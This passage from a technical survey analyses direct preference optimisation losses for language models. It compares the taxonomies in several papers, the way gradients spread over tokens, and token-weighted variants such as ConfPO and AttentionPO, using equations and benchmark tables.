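Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, keep DPO's logistic loss and change only the policy in the denominator of the log-ratio, which they call the prior, $\zeta$. Setting $\zeta$ to the reference policy gives DPO, and seven other priors each give a variant, including SimPO and R-DPO. They motivate the framework by showing that if training also chooses the best prior, the penalty for deviating from it equals the mutual information between prompts and answers, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. But this equality holds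 only if every prompt shares the same prior, and all eight priors depend on the prompt.

Five of the eight also contain the model being trained, which makes the template very loose. Suppose each response belongs to only one pair, and take any positive loss $\mathcal{L}$. Choose $q$ so that $\sigma(q)=e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, and set

$$\zeta(y_w)=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,e^{-q/2\beta},\qquad \zeta(y_l)=\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,e^{q/2\beta}$$

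The template then reproduces any loss $\mathcal{L}$ exactly. Tutunov and colleagues apply the template less broadly. They exclude CPO and ORPO because including them would require extra constraints with no principled basis. The "one" in their title therefore refers to one template. They ran no experiments.

Raheja and Pochhi classify methods by preference model, by how they restrain the policy, and by data. Their general objective, a function of $\beta m$, covers DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC-HF. They also call KTO, SimPO and ORPO special cases, but none of these depends only on the log-ratio margin, so the scheme classifies them without deriving them from the general objective. They claim that their three axes predict failures, but one supporting proposition is incorrect. It states that DPO's loss is more sensitive to the rejected log-probability than to the chosen one, when the two derivatives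 are equal in size.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sort ten losses by seven components:

- length normalisation
- the link function, which turns the margin into a loss
- a target margin
- the reference policy
- contextual scaling, which adjusts beta for each pair according to how certain the reference model is about the text
- rejection sampling, a way of selecting training pairs
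- a supervised fine-tuning term

In a pairwise loss, only length normalisation and the fine-tuning term change the weight ratio. The link function, target margin, reference policy and contextual scaling change the size of the shared weight, and rejection sampling changes the data.

ORPO fits this scheme only approximately. Zhao and colleagues replace its log-odds margin with SimPO's margin divided by $1-p_l$, where $p_l$ is the rejected response's average token probability. This gives 0.41 instead of 0.44 when the chosen and rejected responses have average token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and 0.72 instead of 0.98 when they have 0.8 and 0.6.

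Gorbatovski and colleagues first remove two differences between the methods by giving each one a separate fine-tuning stage and a beta. The methods then differ in their score and their ranking type, which is either pairwise or pointwise. The paper offers no general formula. Its main claim is that ranking type affects results more than the score does.

### Eight losses in five schemes

In the table, brackets mark placements that follow from a scheme's definitions but don't appear in its paper. A dash means the paper doesn't place the loss.

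| Loss | Gorbatovski and colleagues: score, ranking type | Zhao and colleagues: components | Sun and colleagues: distance, target gap | Tutunov and colleagues: prior | Raheja and Pochhi: preference model, restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio, pairwise | Logistic link, reference policy | KL, infinite | Reference policy | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL |
| IPO | Log-ratio, pairwise | Squared link, reference policy | Squared, ½ | — | Squared margin, implicit KL and margin |
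| SLiC-HF | (Log-probability, pairwise) | Hinge link, reference policy, fine-tuning term | — | — | Hinge function of the margin |
| CPO | (Log-probability, pairwise) | Logistic link, fine-tuning term | — | Needs an added constraint | — |
| SimPO | Log-probability per token, pairwise | Logistic link, length normalisation, target margin | KL, only without a target margin | Contains the trained model and the labels | Bradley-Terry, target margin |
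| ORPO | Log-odds, pairwise | Logistic link, length normalisation, implicit contextual scaling, fine-tuning term | — | Needs an added constraint | Odds ratio, fine-tuning term |
| KTO | (Log-ratio, pointwise) | — | — | — | Prospect theory, implicit KL |
| Cal-DPO | Log-ratio, pointwise | — | — | — | — |

All eight losses train on a fixed dataset, so the data axes don't separate them. The gaps for KTO and Cal-DPO arise because RPO and the mutual-information template both extend DPO's derivation, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only in the difference between two scores. Neither can therefore accommodate pointwise losses.

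A loss's placement can depend on which version is being classified. For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues and Raheja and Pochhi both include a reference policy, whereas Yuan and colleagues analysed a version that uses plain log-probabilities.

### Losses that fit badly

Cal-DPO contains a DPO-like pairwise term, yet Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise. The pairwise term itself is a poor reason to object, because at the tuned beta of 0.0003 it starts with a weight of 0.5, against 3,333 from the squared terms. A better reason is that the squared terms also contain a comparison:

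$$\Big(h_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(h_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\tfrac12\Big(m-\tfrac1\beta\Big)^2+\tfrac12\,(h_w+h_l)^2$$

The first term on the right is half of an IPO loss with half the beta. Only the last term changes when both log-ratios shift by the same amount, and its gradient is zero at the start of training. So Cal-DPO is a pairwise loss plus a penalty on the pair's shared level. Its sensitivity to joint shifts justifies keeping it out of the pairwise group, but a continuous scale would describe it better than two categories. Varying the coefficient of the last term would also isolate the effect of ranking type better than comparing losses that differ in several ways.

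KTO judges each response alone, but against a reference point $z$ shared across the batch, so the weight on one response depends on the others. This doesn't make KTO pairwise, because $z$ doesn't cancel a fall in both of a pair's log-ratios. With beta at 0.1, both $\lambda$s at 1 and log-ratios of −5 and −15, KTO's weights are 0.024 and 0.015 when $z$ is 0, a ratio of 1.6. Because $z$ tracks the KL divergence from the reference policy, it can only rise from 0. Raising it to 1 lowers the weights to 0.015 and 0.007 and increases their ratio to 2.1. A reference point equal to each pair's own average score would cancel the fall and make the two weights equal.

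SimPO has no reference policy, and four of the papers give different accounts of what takes its place. The uniform policy that Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest doesn't supply the target margin $\gamma$. Sun and colleagues use a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length, and recover SimPO only when $\gamma$ is zero. Even in that case, recovering SimPO seems to need another step, because subtracting a multiple of the length from a log-probability is not the same as dividing by the length.

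Tutunov and colleagues recover both features using a prior that contains the trained model and depends on which response won. However, their derivation assumes that the prior stays fixed when solving for the best policy, and this prior changes with the policy. SimPO therefore fits their final formula, but their derivation does not justify it.

*RainbowPO* gives a more useful account, reading $\gamma$ as a hypothetical reference policy that already ranks every training pair correctly. Under this policy, the chosen response's average token probability is always $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times the rejected one's. (The paper prints $e^{\gamma}$, but its loss requires the division by $\beta$.) On this reading, two of the seven components, the reference policy and the target margin, are really one, because each subtracts an amount fixed during training from the score difference. The amount varies from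 pair to pair in DPO and is constant in SimPO.

### Adding RainbowPO's components together

Zhao and colleagues tested the components on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. Three epochs of DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% to 41.88%. The table shows how many percentage points each component added, first to DPO and then to DPO with length normalisation. The mixed reference policy combines the real reference policy with SimPO's constant.

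| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | — |
| Mixed reference policy | −1.70 | +3.18 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +1.65 |
| Squared link function | −2.35 | Not reported |
| Target margin | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| Fine-tuning term | Not reported | −4.37 |

Three components change sign between the columns. Zhao and colleagues had called the components mathematically orthogonal, but they conclude that they are "not empirically independent". The components' effects can't simply be added up, even though a taxonomy can list them separately.

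The final method, RainbowPO, combines length normalisation, the mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. Adding them in that order raised the win rate to 44.27%, then 47.45%, then 51.66%, although 1.07 points of the last increase came from adjusting the learning-rate warm-up. The order again affected how much each component appeared to contribute. Adding length normalisation first raised the win rate by 2.39 points, but removing it from the finished method lowered the win rate by 5.98. Removing the mixed reference policy lowered it by only 1.14 points, about one standard error of the difference, and the model without it scored slightly higher under a second judge, Llama 3 70B.

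Averaged over both judges, with and without length correction, length normalisation produced the largest gain of any single addition to DPO (1.76 points), and the fine-tuning term produced the largest loss in either column (2.26 points). These are the two components that change the weight ratio, which suggests that the ratio matters more than the shape of the link function, at least for this model and dataset.

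More careful tuning alone improved DPO by most of the amount that length normalisation did. In another comparison, a retuned DPO reached 43.65% after three epochs, 0.62 points below the length-normalised version. RainbowPO and SimPO scored almost the same after one epoch (48.08% and 47.96%), but RainbowPO was ahead after three (51.66% to 48.40%).

The experiment also cannot rank all the axes. Every combination it tested was pairwise, so it cannot show how ranking type affects the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied ranking type but left length normalisation as it was in each original method. The two papers can therefore emphasise different axes without contradicting each other.

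### One family with different results

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that losses sharing a template can produce different results. They used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the training pairs and to score the trained models. Their results therefore don't depend on how well a dataset's preferences match an unrelated benchmark, but they show only how well each loss does by that model's scoring. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts against the fine-tuned starting model. The 8-billion-parameter results average three runs, and the 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

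| Loss | In the RPO family | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Only without a target margin | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| RPO with KL distance | Yes | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO with squared distance | Yes | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| KTO | No | 62.8% | 68.2% |

The two RPO losses used the same pairs and target rewards and differed only in the distance, yet their results were 10 points apart on the smaller model and 7 on the larger. Perhaps pairs with large reward gaps dominated the squared loss, since a pair's initial weight under that loss grows in proportion to its target gap, while the weight under the KL distance has an upper limit. KTO, which lies outside the family, tied with the squared version on the smaller model.

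Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO, SimPO and RPO with the KL distance perform similarly when well tuned. The results on the smaller model support this, but on the larger model SimPO trailed DPO by 5 points on these prompts and by 2 on prompts like those used in training.

The source of the responses and rewards mattered at least as much as the choice among these three losses. Using four responses per prompt instead of two did not significantly improve results. But when the model generated new responses during training and the judge scored them, RPO with the KL distance rose from 72.3% to 77.9% on the smaller model and from 81.0% to 85.5% on the larger. When a reward model trained on the preference pairs replaced the judge during training, the same procedure reached only 58.5% on the smaller model and 52.2% on the larger.

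## How one response-level weight spreads over tokens

The taxonomies sort losses by how they treat whole responses, but a model predicts one token at a time. A rejected response may be correct apart from one wrong number, yet DPO gives every token in it the same coefficient. The tokens still contribute very unequally to the update, because some have much larger gradients than others and some gradients cancel.

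### One coefficient for every token

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. For one pair, DPO's descent direction becomes

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=d\sum_{i=1}^{n_w}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})-d\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,y_{l,<i})$$

with $d=\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. In the worked pair with log-ratios of +5 and −5, $d$ is 0.027. Each response has 100 tokens, so this number multiplies 200 token gradients, with a minus sign for the rejected ones. Any loss that depends on a response only through its total log-probability treats all the tokens in that response alike. That includes SimPO and ORPO, but not unlikelihood training.

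The coefficient is also the same for every token, regardless of how far each has already moved. Suppose the log-probability of one wrong number in the rejected response has fallen by 10, which accounts for the whole margin of 10. DPO still pushes that number's probability down with the same coefficient as tokens that have not moved at all, and the coefficient shrinks for all of them together.

### Why surprising tokens have longer gradients

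Let $z_j$ be the logit of token $j$ in the vocabulary and $p_j$ its probability. If the response's next token is $k$, its log-probability is $\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\log p_k}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}1-p_k & \text{if } j=k\\ -p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The absolute values of these entries add up to $2(1-p_k)$. The Euclidean length depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens, but it lies between $1-p_k$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p_k)$.

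| Probability of the token | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.014 |

A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore has a logit gradient at least 63 times shorter than one predicted with probability 0.1, or 90 times shorter by the sum of absolute values. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, conclude that a few surprising tokens determine the direction of a response's summed gradient. In a 100-token response with 90 tokens at 0.99 and 10 at 0.1, the ten surprising tokens account for 91% of the tokens' total gradient size, measured by the sum of absolute values.

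The ratio of two tokens' parameter-gradient lengths need not match the ratio of their logit-gradient lengths, because the model's parameters affect the logits differently in different contexts. For the output layer, the parameter gradient's length equals the logit gradient's length times the hidden embedding's length. Deeper layers could lengthen some tokens' gradients more than others.

Measurements suggest that the pattern still holds. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) computed token gradients over the full parameters of Llama 3 8B. In ten sampled sentences, most tokens had small gradient norms and a few had very large ones, in both chosen and rejected responses. Throughout training, a token's gradient norm had a strong negative rank correlation with its log-probability, and tokens with below-average probability had clearly larger norms than the rest.

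Yoon and colleagues explain the correlation by writing the gradient's length as $\|\nabla\pi\|/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. They estimate that the denominator accounts for more of the variation than the numerator. But the numerator contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels the denominator, which is also the problem with the probability-ratio argument about rejected responses. The factor $1-p_k$ is a simpler explanation. It doesn't depend on preference labels, so we should expect much the same correlation on any text, including text that nobody has judged.

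### Which shared tokens cancel

In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for five numbers in descending order, and both responses open with "The numbers arranged in descending order would be". Throughout this opening, the model predicts the same tokens from the same preceding text, so the token gradients in the two responses are identical. DPO adds the gradients from one response and subtracts those from the other, both with coefficient $d$, so they cancel.

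This cancellation requires equal weights. Otherwise, each shared token's gradient is scaled by $d_w-d_l$. In CPO, the likelihood term makes this difference a constant $\lambda$, so the model keeps training to imitate the shared opening. In SimPO, a longer chosen response gets the smaller weight, which lowers the probability of the shared opening.

Later in the example, both answers contain the words "first number in the new arrangement is". The gradients for these words do not cancel, because the words follow different lists of numbers. The model may assign the same word a probability of 0.9 in one answer and 0.8 in the other, and the two gradients then differ in length and usually in direction.

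Tokens whose contributions to the update cancel can still change in probability, because the update changes parameters that their probabilities depend on.

### A pair that differs in one word

Yuan and colleagues worked out what these rules imply for pairs that differ in only one token. They start with one-token responses and a model that has only its output layer trainable and assigns equal probability to each of $M$ tokens. The chosen and rejected gradients then have an inner product of $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the hidden embedding. Because this is negative, DPO raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one.

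The even spread is unnecessary. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, their effects on all the other logits cancel, as before, which leaves +1 on the chosen logit and −1 on the rejected one. If the tokens have probabilities $q_w$ and $q_l$, one step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $1-q_w+q_l$, which is never negative. The hidden embedding must stay frozen, however, because changing it can make the chosen token less likely, as in the example of "No" and "Never".

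If the two responses share an opening and differ only in the last token, training still makes the preferred last token more likely and the rejected one less likely. As a side effect, the probability of the shared opening can rise or fall, by the same amount in both responses. If the opening is long, this change can outweigh the change at the last token, so both responses become more likely or both become less likely.

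In their third result, the differing token is in the middle of the response. The result uses trainable logits and the DPOP paper's assumption that the model gives each later shared token at least as much probability after the chosen word as after the rejected one, and each alternative token at most as much. In the table below, the chosen word has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected word 0.3. Each later shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected one, and two equally likely alternatives share the rest. The coefficient and learning rate are both 1.

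| Position | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each token before the different word | 0 | 0 |
| The different word | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Each token after it | −0.015 | −0.03 |

The later tokens lose probability in both responses because they are more surprising after the rejected word, so the downward push has the longer gradient. The theorem gives the sign of the change at each position, but not the sign of the total. In this example, the chosen response as a whole gains probability unless more than 53 tokens follow the different word. If the later tokens had a probability of only 0.4 after the rejected word, 11 would be enough to make the chosen response fall. If they were instead more likely after the rejected word, they would gain probability. (The theorem as printed swaps the two probabilities in the formula for the different word, but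 the proof has them right.)

The proof also relies on an assumption that the theorem doesn't state, which is that both pushes act on the same logits. This is consistent if each position has one trainable set of logits plus a fixed offset for the context. If the logits after the two words were separate parameters, the chosen response's logits would receive only the upward push, and its later tokens would become more likely. In effect, the theorem assumes that an update in one context changes the logits almost equally in the other. That is plausible when the contexts differ by one word, but less so when the answers have little in common.

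### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 small to label short statements as positive or negative, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They wrote the responses in four formats, and the rejected response always had the wrong label.

| Format | Example of a chosen response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Chosen response gained probability; the cosine between the two gradients soon became negative |
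| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Chosen response lost probability; the cosine was positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Chosen response lost more; the cosine was higher |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | In one example, the gradients of the two sentiment words had a negative cosine; matching words had much higher ones, some close to 1 |

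The theory predicts this ordering, and the formats differ in little besides the number of shared tokens. However, neither suffix format met the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, so to first order it should have risen. The approximation, which Yuan and colleagues concede is loose, may have contributed to this mismatch. Interactions between pairs may have contributed too, because "positive" is the right word for some statements and the wrong one for others.

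High cosines on the matching words don't settle the question either, because a cosine doesn't measure the length of the gradients. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 probably predicted "based on my judgement" with near certainty after either sentiment word. The logit gradients for those words and the losses in the theorem would then be tiny. So the experiment is good evidence that shared endings make the chosen response's probability more likely to fall, but weaker evidence about why.

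### The token-level reading of DPO

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO can learn which tokens made a response better or worse, a task known as credit assignment, despite the equal coefficients. A trained model has a log-ratio for every token, and beta times that log-ratio can serve as the token's reward.

DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. This one treats each token as a choice, made after seeing the text so far. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a response's reward equal to the sum of its token rewards. It also assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and finish with an end marker, after which there is no further reward. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a partial text $s$, meaning the most future reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that a policy can expect from there. Under the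 optimal policy, the log-ratio $h^*_i$ of token $i$ satisfies

$$\beta h^*_i=r_i+V(s_{i+1})-V(s_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the token's reward, $s_i$ is the text before it and $s_{i+1}$ is the text including it. A token's score is thus its own reward plus the change in the response's prospects. When we add up a whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the total reward minus $V$ of the prompt remains. That last term equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ and cancels between the two responses, as before, so the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

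For example, suppose beta is 1 and a response can begin with A or B, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The first token determines the rest of the response, and only A leads to a correct final answer, which earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy chooses A 73% of the time. A's log-ratio is +0.38 and B's is −0.62. Every later token's log-ratio is zero, so the first token gets all the credit even though the reward comes at the end.

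That is a property of the optimal policy, whereas a training pair constrains only two sums of token log-ratios, one for each response. In the worked pair, the margin of 10 could come from a single token, or from a log-ratio of +0.05 on each chosen token and −0.05 on each rejected one, and the loss would be the same. Tokens in a shared opening cancel in the margin, so the pair gives no information about their rewards. Many pairs can narrow down the possibilities, for instance if the same error appears in many rejected responses among otherwise ordinary words. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned token rewards are to the true ones.

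The true rewards are not unique either. Adding $\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)$ to each token's reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. We can therefore treat the log-ratios as one convenient way to divide the total among tokens, but we can't infer the judge's reasons from them.

### What the token rewards look like

The direct evidence for credit assignment in *From r to Q* is qualitative and comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on TL;DR. The main example uses a Reddit post whose writer has a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job and asks whether to negotiate. Rafailov and colleagues edited a correct summary of the post so that the offer became $250,000 and the job a management position. The model's token rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The paper calls this an encouraging early sign that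 needs larger studies. A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), overstates the evidence by describing the capability as "demonstrated".

The edited words are both wrong and surprising, so the squeezing effect could lower their log-ratios even if the model had learned nothing about errors. Inserting correct details that are equally surprising would be a useful control.

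A token can have a negative reward without being an error. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's next-token predictions is minus the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, so it is never positive. An ordinary token that the reference policy would write therefore tends to have a slightly negative reward wherever training has changed the prediction. Rafailov and colleagues use the same identity to explain why chosen responses lose probability when the reference policy has learned to imitate them.

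They also used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step, to find more probable summaries. If the token-level reading is right, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts, but with more candidates the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. These results are consistent with a useful token-level signal, but they don't show that individual tokens get the right credit.

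*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less favourable example, a pair in which DPO's rewards are nearly uniform. They are lower for several wrong tokens but don't reflect subtler differences between the answers. The paper uses this example to motivate a rival method, and one pair can't settle the question either way.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token rewards throughout a DPO run. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training were often different from those at the end. They cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks got too much credit, and suggest that this noise occurs early in training. The rankings moved closer to the final one over time, but this would happen even if the final ranking were poor. The rewards also fluctuated more where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token, with a rank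 correlation of 0.86 between its uncertainty and the variance of the reward over the later checkpoints. A token's reward may therefore be large partly because the reference policy was uncertain at that position.

### Relevance or surprise

A rare name in an opening shared by both responses can have one of the longest gradients in each, yet contribute nothing to a DPO update because the two gradients cancel. A short gradient can also belong to a token that matters. If the model predicts a wrong digit with probability 0.99, the digit's logit gradient is among the shortest in the response, even if that digit is the entire reason for the rejection.

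Surprise and relevance tend to coincide when both responses come from the same model. Two samples that have been identical so far differ at the next token with probability $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$. This is about 2% if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 90% if ten tokens are equally likely. Most first differences therefore occur where the model is uncertain, which is also where gradients are large. Many of these differences don't affect the preference, however, because they are just choices between synonyms.

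Yoon and colleagues tested how useful the surprising tokens are by training models with SimPO on only part of each response. Training on only the tokens with above-average probability brought no improvement on AlpacaEval 2, although the models learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses on those tokens. Training on only the tokens with below-average probability worked better than training on all tokens. The length-controlled win rate was 28.9% against 27.1% for the Mistral base model, and 28.3% against 27.0% for the Llama base model. Random selections of the same size gave 23.3% for Mistral and 24.0% for Llama.

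The random control shows that training on fewer tokens doesn't help in itself. It doesn't show whether the below-average tokens help because they affect the preference or because they are improbable, since they contribute most of the gradient and a random selection discards much of it. A better control would compare tokens with equal probabilities, some of which affect the preference and some of which don't.

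Dutulescu and colleagues argue that whether lowering a rejected token's probability harms the chosen response depends on the angle between the token's gradient and the chosen response's gradient, which can't be determined from the gradient's length. In their comparison, TI-DPO, which weights tokens by gradient length, averaged 40.91 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for DPO. This is only mild evidence against using length, because TI-DPO measures gradients with respect to the input embeddings instead of the parameters. The sentiment example illustrates their point more directly, because lowering the probability of the wrong sentiment word helps the right one, but lowering the probability of "judgement" in the rejected response also lowers it in the chosen one.

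## Methods that give tokens different weights

Several methods replace DPO's single coefficient with a separate weight for each token. They differ in how they identify the tokens that matter. Most of them also change the balance between the two responses, so it is hard to tell which change produces their gains.

### The token-weighted loss

Let $h_{w,i}$ and $h_{l,i}$ be the log-ratios of single tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and let $c_{w,i}$ and $c_{l,i}$ be the weights on those tokens. The margin becomes a difference of weighted sums:

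$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta M),\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^{n_w}c_{w,i}\,h_{w,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}c_{l,i}\,h_{l,i}$$

If training treats the weights as constants, the descent direction is

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\Big(\sum_{i}c_{w,i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})-\sum_{i}c_{l,i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,y_{l,<i})\Big)$$

DPO sets every weight to 1. SimPO replaces the log-ratios with log-probabilities and sets every weight to one over the response's length.

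Each weight appears twice, once on the token's gradient and once inside $M$. In the pair with log-ratios of +5 and −5, one wrong number might account for −4 of the rejected response's −5. If that number gets a weight of 3 and the other 99 rejected tokens get 0.98, which keeps the average at 1, the margin rises from 10 to 18. With beta at 0.1, the shared factor then drops from 0.027 to 0.014. The wrong number's coefficient rises to 0.043, while every other token's roughly halves. Extra weight on a token that has already moved therefore makes the shared factor for the whole pair shrink sooner.

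The average token weight in each response affects the loss separately from how the weights vary within the response. If every chosen token has a weight of 1 and every rejected token has a weight of 0.5, the loss simply weights the chosen response twice as much as the rejected one. When both responses lose probability and their log-ratios fall from +5 and −5 to −5 and −15, the margin falls from 7.5 to 2.5. The loss therefore increases, as it would with separate logistic terms.

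The derivation of DPO does not fully hold when tokens have different weights, because a weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the logarithm of one probability distribution over another. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore call their version a surrogate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, start from reinforcement learning with a token-weighted penalty and derive a policy that is only near-optimal. They bound its distance from the true optimum, but the bound is uninformative at the weights they use. The heaviest token in a typical response gets about 33 times the average weight, and the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, unless training barely changes any token's probability.

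### Why TDPO counts as equal weighting

TDPO (Token-level DPO) derives its loss from token-by-token rewards, yet Dutulescu and colleagues describe it as weighting all tokens equally. TDPO keeps DPO's sum of log-ratios and adds two terms, one for each response. Each term adds up the KL divergence between the reference policy's and the trained model's next-token predictions along that response. Every log-ratio still has a coefficient of 1, so a wrong number and a comma get the same weight in this sum.

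TDPO's KL terms vary by position. The gradient of such a term with respect to the logits at one position is the trained model's probabilities minus the reference policy's. This difference is zero at every position at the start of training. Later it depends on how far the model's prediction has moved from the reference policy's, whether or not the token affected the preference. TDPO therefore controls drift at each position but does not assign tokens credit for the preference.

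Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, blame this for TDPO's weak results in their tests. On Arena-Hard, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 25.4% before TDPO training and 23.4% after.

### Where the weights come from

TIS-DPO (Token-level Importance Sampling DPO) uses two extra models, one that favours good answers and one that favours bad ones. The gap between the probabilities they assign to a token determines its weight. Developers can obtain the two models by prompting or by training. Dutulescu and colleagues trained the first with DPO and the second with DPO on reversed labels.

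SePO (Selective Preference Optimization) also contrasts two models, but uses the result as a mask that keeps some tokens and gives the rest a weight of zero. It trains one model with DPO on part of the data and compares it with the reference policy. If the mask were trained on the same loss as the model, the loss could fall simply because the mask removed tokens that reduce the margin, with no improvement in what the model writes. Learning the mask beforehand avoids this problem.

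2D-DPO gets its weights from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which scores every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted average of the five scores becomes the coefficient of every token in the sentence. For the rejected response, this makes sense only if normalisation turns low quality into a large coefficient. The method then matches the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one. Each matched pair has its own logistic term, so the gradient from one pair can shrink while the others continue to train.

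Li and colleagues tested 2D-DPO on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tuned each competing method separately. On AlpacaEval 2, 2D-DPO had length-controlled win rates of 31.5% and 32.1%, against 29.1% and 31.7% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, it led DPO by about one point on both models, with confidence intervals of roughly ±2 points. A version that used only the helpfulness scores came within half a point of the full method on all four measurements. So the sentence scores may help a little, but the gain might also come from selecting and matching the sentences. The main experiments do not include a version with the same matching and equal weights.

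Huang and colleagues' method, AttentionPO, takes its weights from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. It shows the starting model both responses and asks which is better. Each response token's weight is based on how strongly the model's one-token verdict attends to it in the last layer, averaged over both orders of the responses. AttentionPO then rescales the weights to average 1 and sets the first token's weight to that average, because models attend heavily to first tokens whatever they contain. The tokens with the largest weights were mostly verdict-like words such as "Yes", "True" and "Neutral".

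AttentionPO's results relative to DPO varied by model and benchmark. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, against 49.0% for DPO and 56.8% for SimPO, but scored 2 points below DPO on Arena-Hard. On the fine-tuned base model, it scored 11 points above DPO on Arena-Hard but 1.3 points below it on AlpacaEval. Most competing methods used settings that Meng and colleagues had already tuned, but TDPO and TI-DPO did not, and neither moved the base model far from its starting score.

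An ablation also casts some doubt on the explanation, because attention from the first layer worked better than attention from the middle layers. The first layer comes before nearly all of the processing needed to judge quality. Perhaps the weights help partly because they pick out certain kinds of word. The main ablations did not test this with random or shuffled weights.

| Method | Source of the weights | Form | Extra work |
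|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Trained model's probability for each token | Mask on both responses | None |
| AttentionPO | Starting model's attention while it compares the responses | Continuous, both responses | Two forward passes per pair |
| TIS-DPO | Probability gap between two contrasting models | Continuous, both responses | Two prompted or trained models |
| SePO | Gap between a separately trained model and the reference policy | Mask on both responses | One trained model |
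| 2D-DPO | GPT-4o's sentence scores | One weight per sentence, both responses | Scoring every sentence on five aspects |
| GAW-PO | Alignment of token gradients | Continuous, rejected response only | About 1.5 training runs |

### ConfPO, from probabilities to a mask

Yoon and colleagues built ConfPO on the finding that surprising tokens have larger gradients. It needs only the token probabilities that SimPO already computes in the forward pass. ConfPO averages these probabilities within each response, keeps the tokens at or below that average, and uses the mean log-probability of the kept tokens in SimPO's loss. It repeats the selection at every training step with the current model.

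Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. ConfPO drops the third token because its probability is above the average of 0.53, and gives the other two a weight of one half each. SimPO gives all three a weight of one third. The score is −0.80 with SimPO and −1.15 with ConfPO. The tokens ConfPO keeps have lower and more variable log-probabilities, which probably explains why it tended to work best with a smaller beta than SimPO.

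ConfPO keeps only the tokens whose probability is below their response's average, which has two side effects not covered in its stated motivation. First, a chosen token can be dropped when training raises its probability above the average, while a rejected token that becomes less likely usually stays in. Second, the two responses have different averages, so a shared opening token with a probability of 0.6 is kept in a response that averages 0.65 and dropped in one that averages 0.55, and its two gradients no longer cancel. ConfPO kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

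| Starting model | SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | 27.0% | 28.3% |
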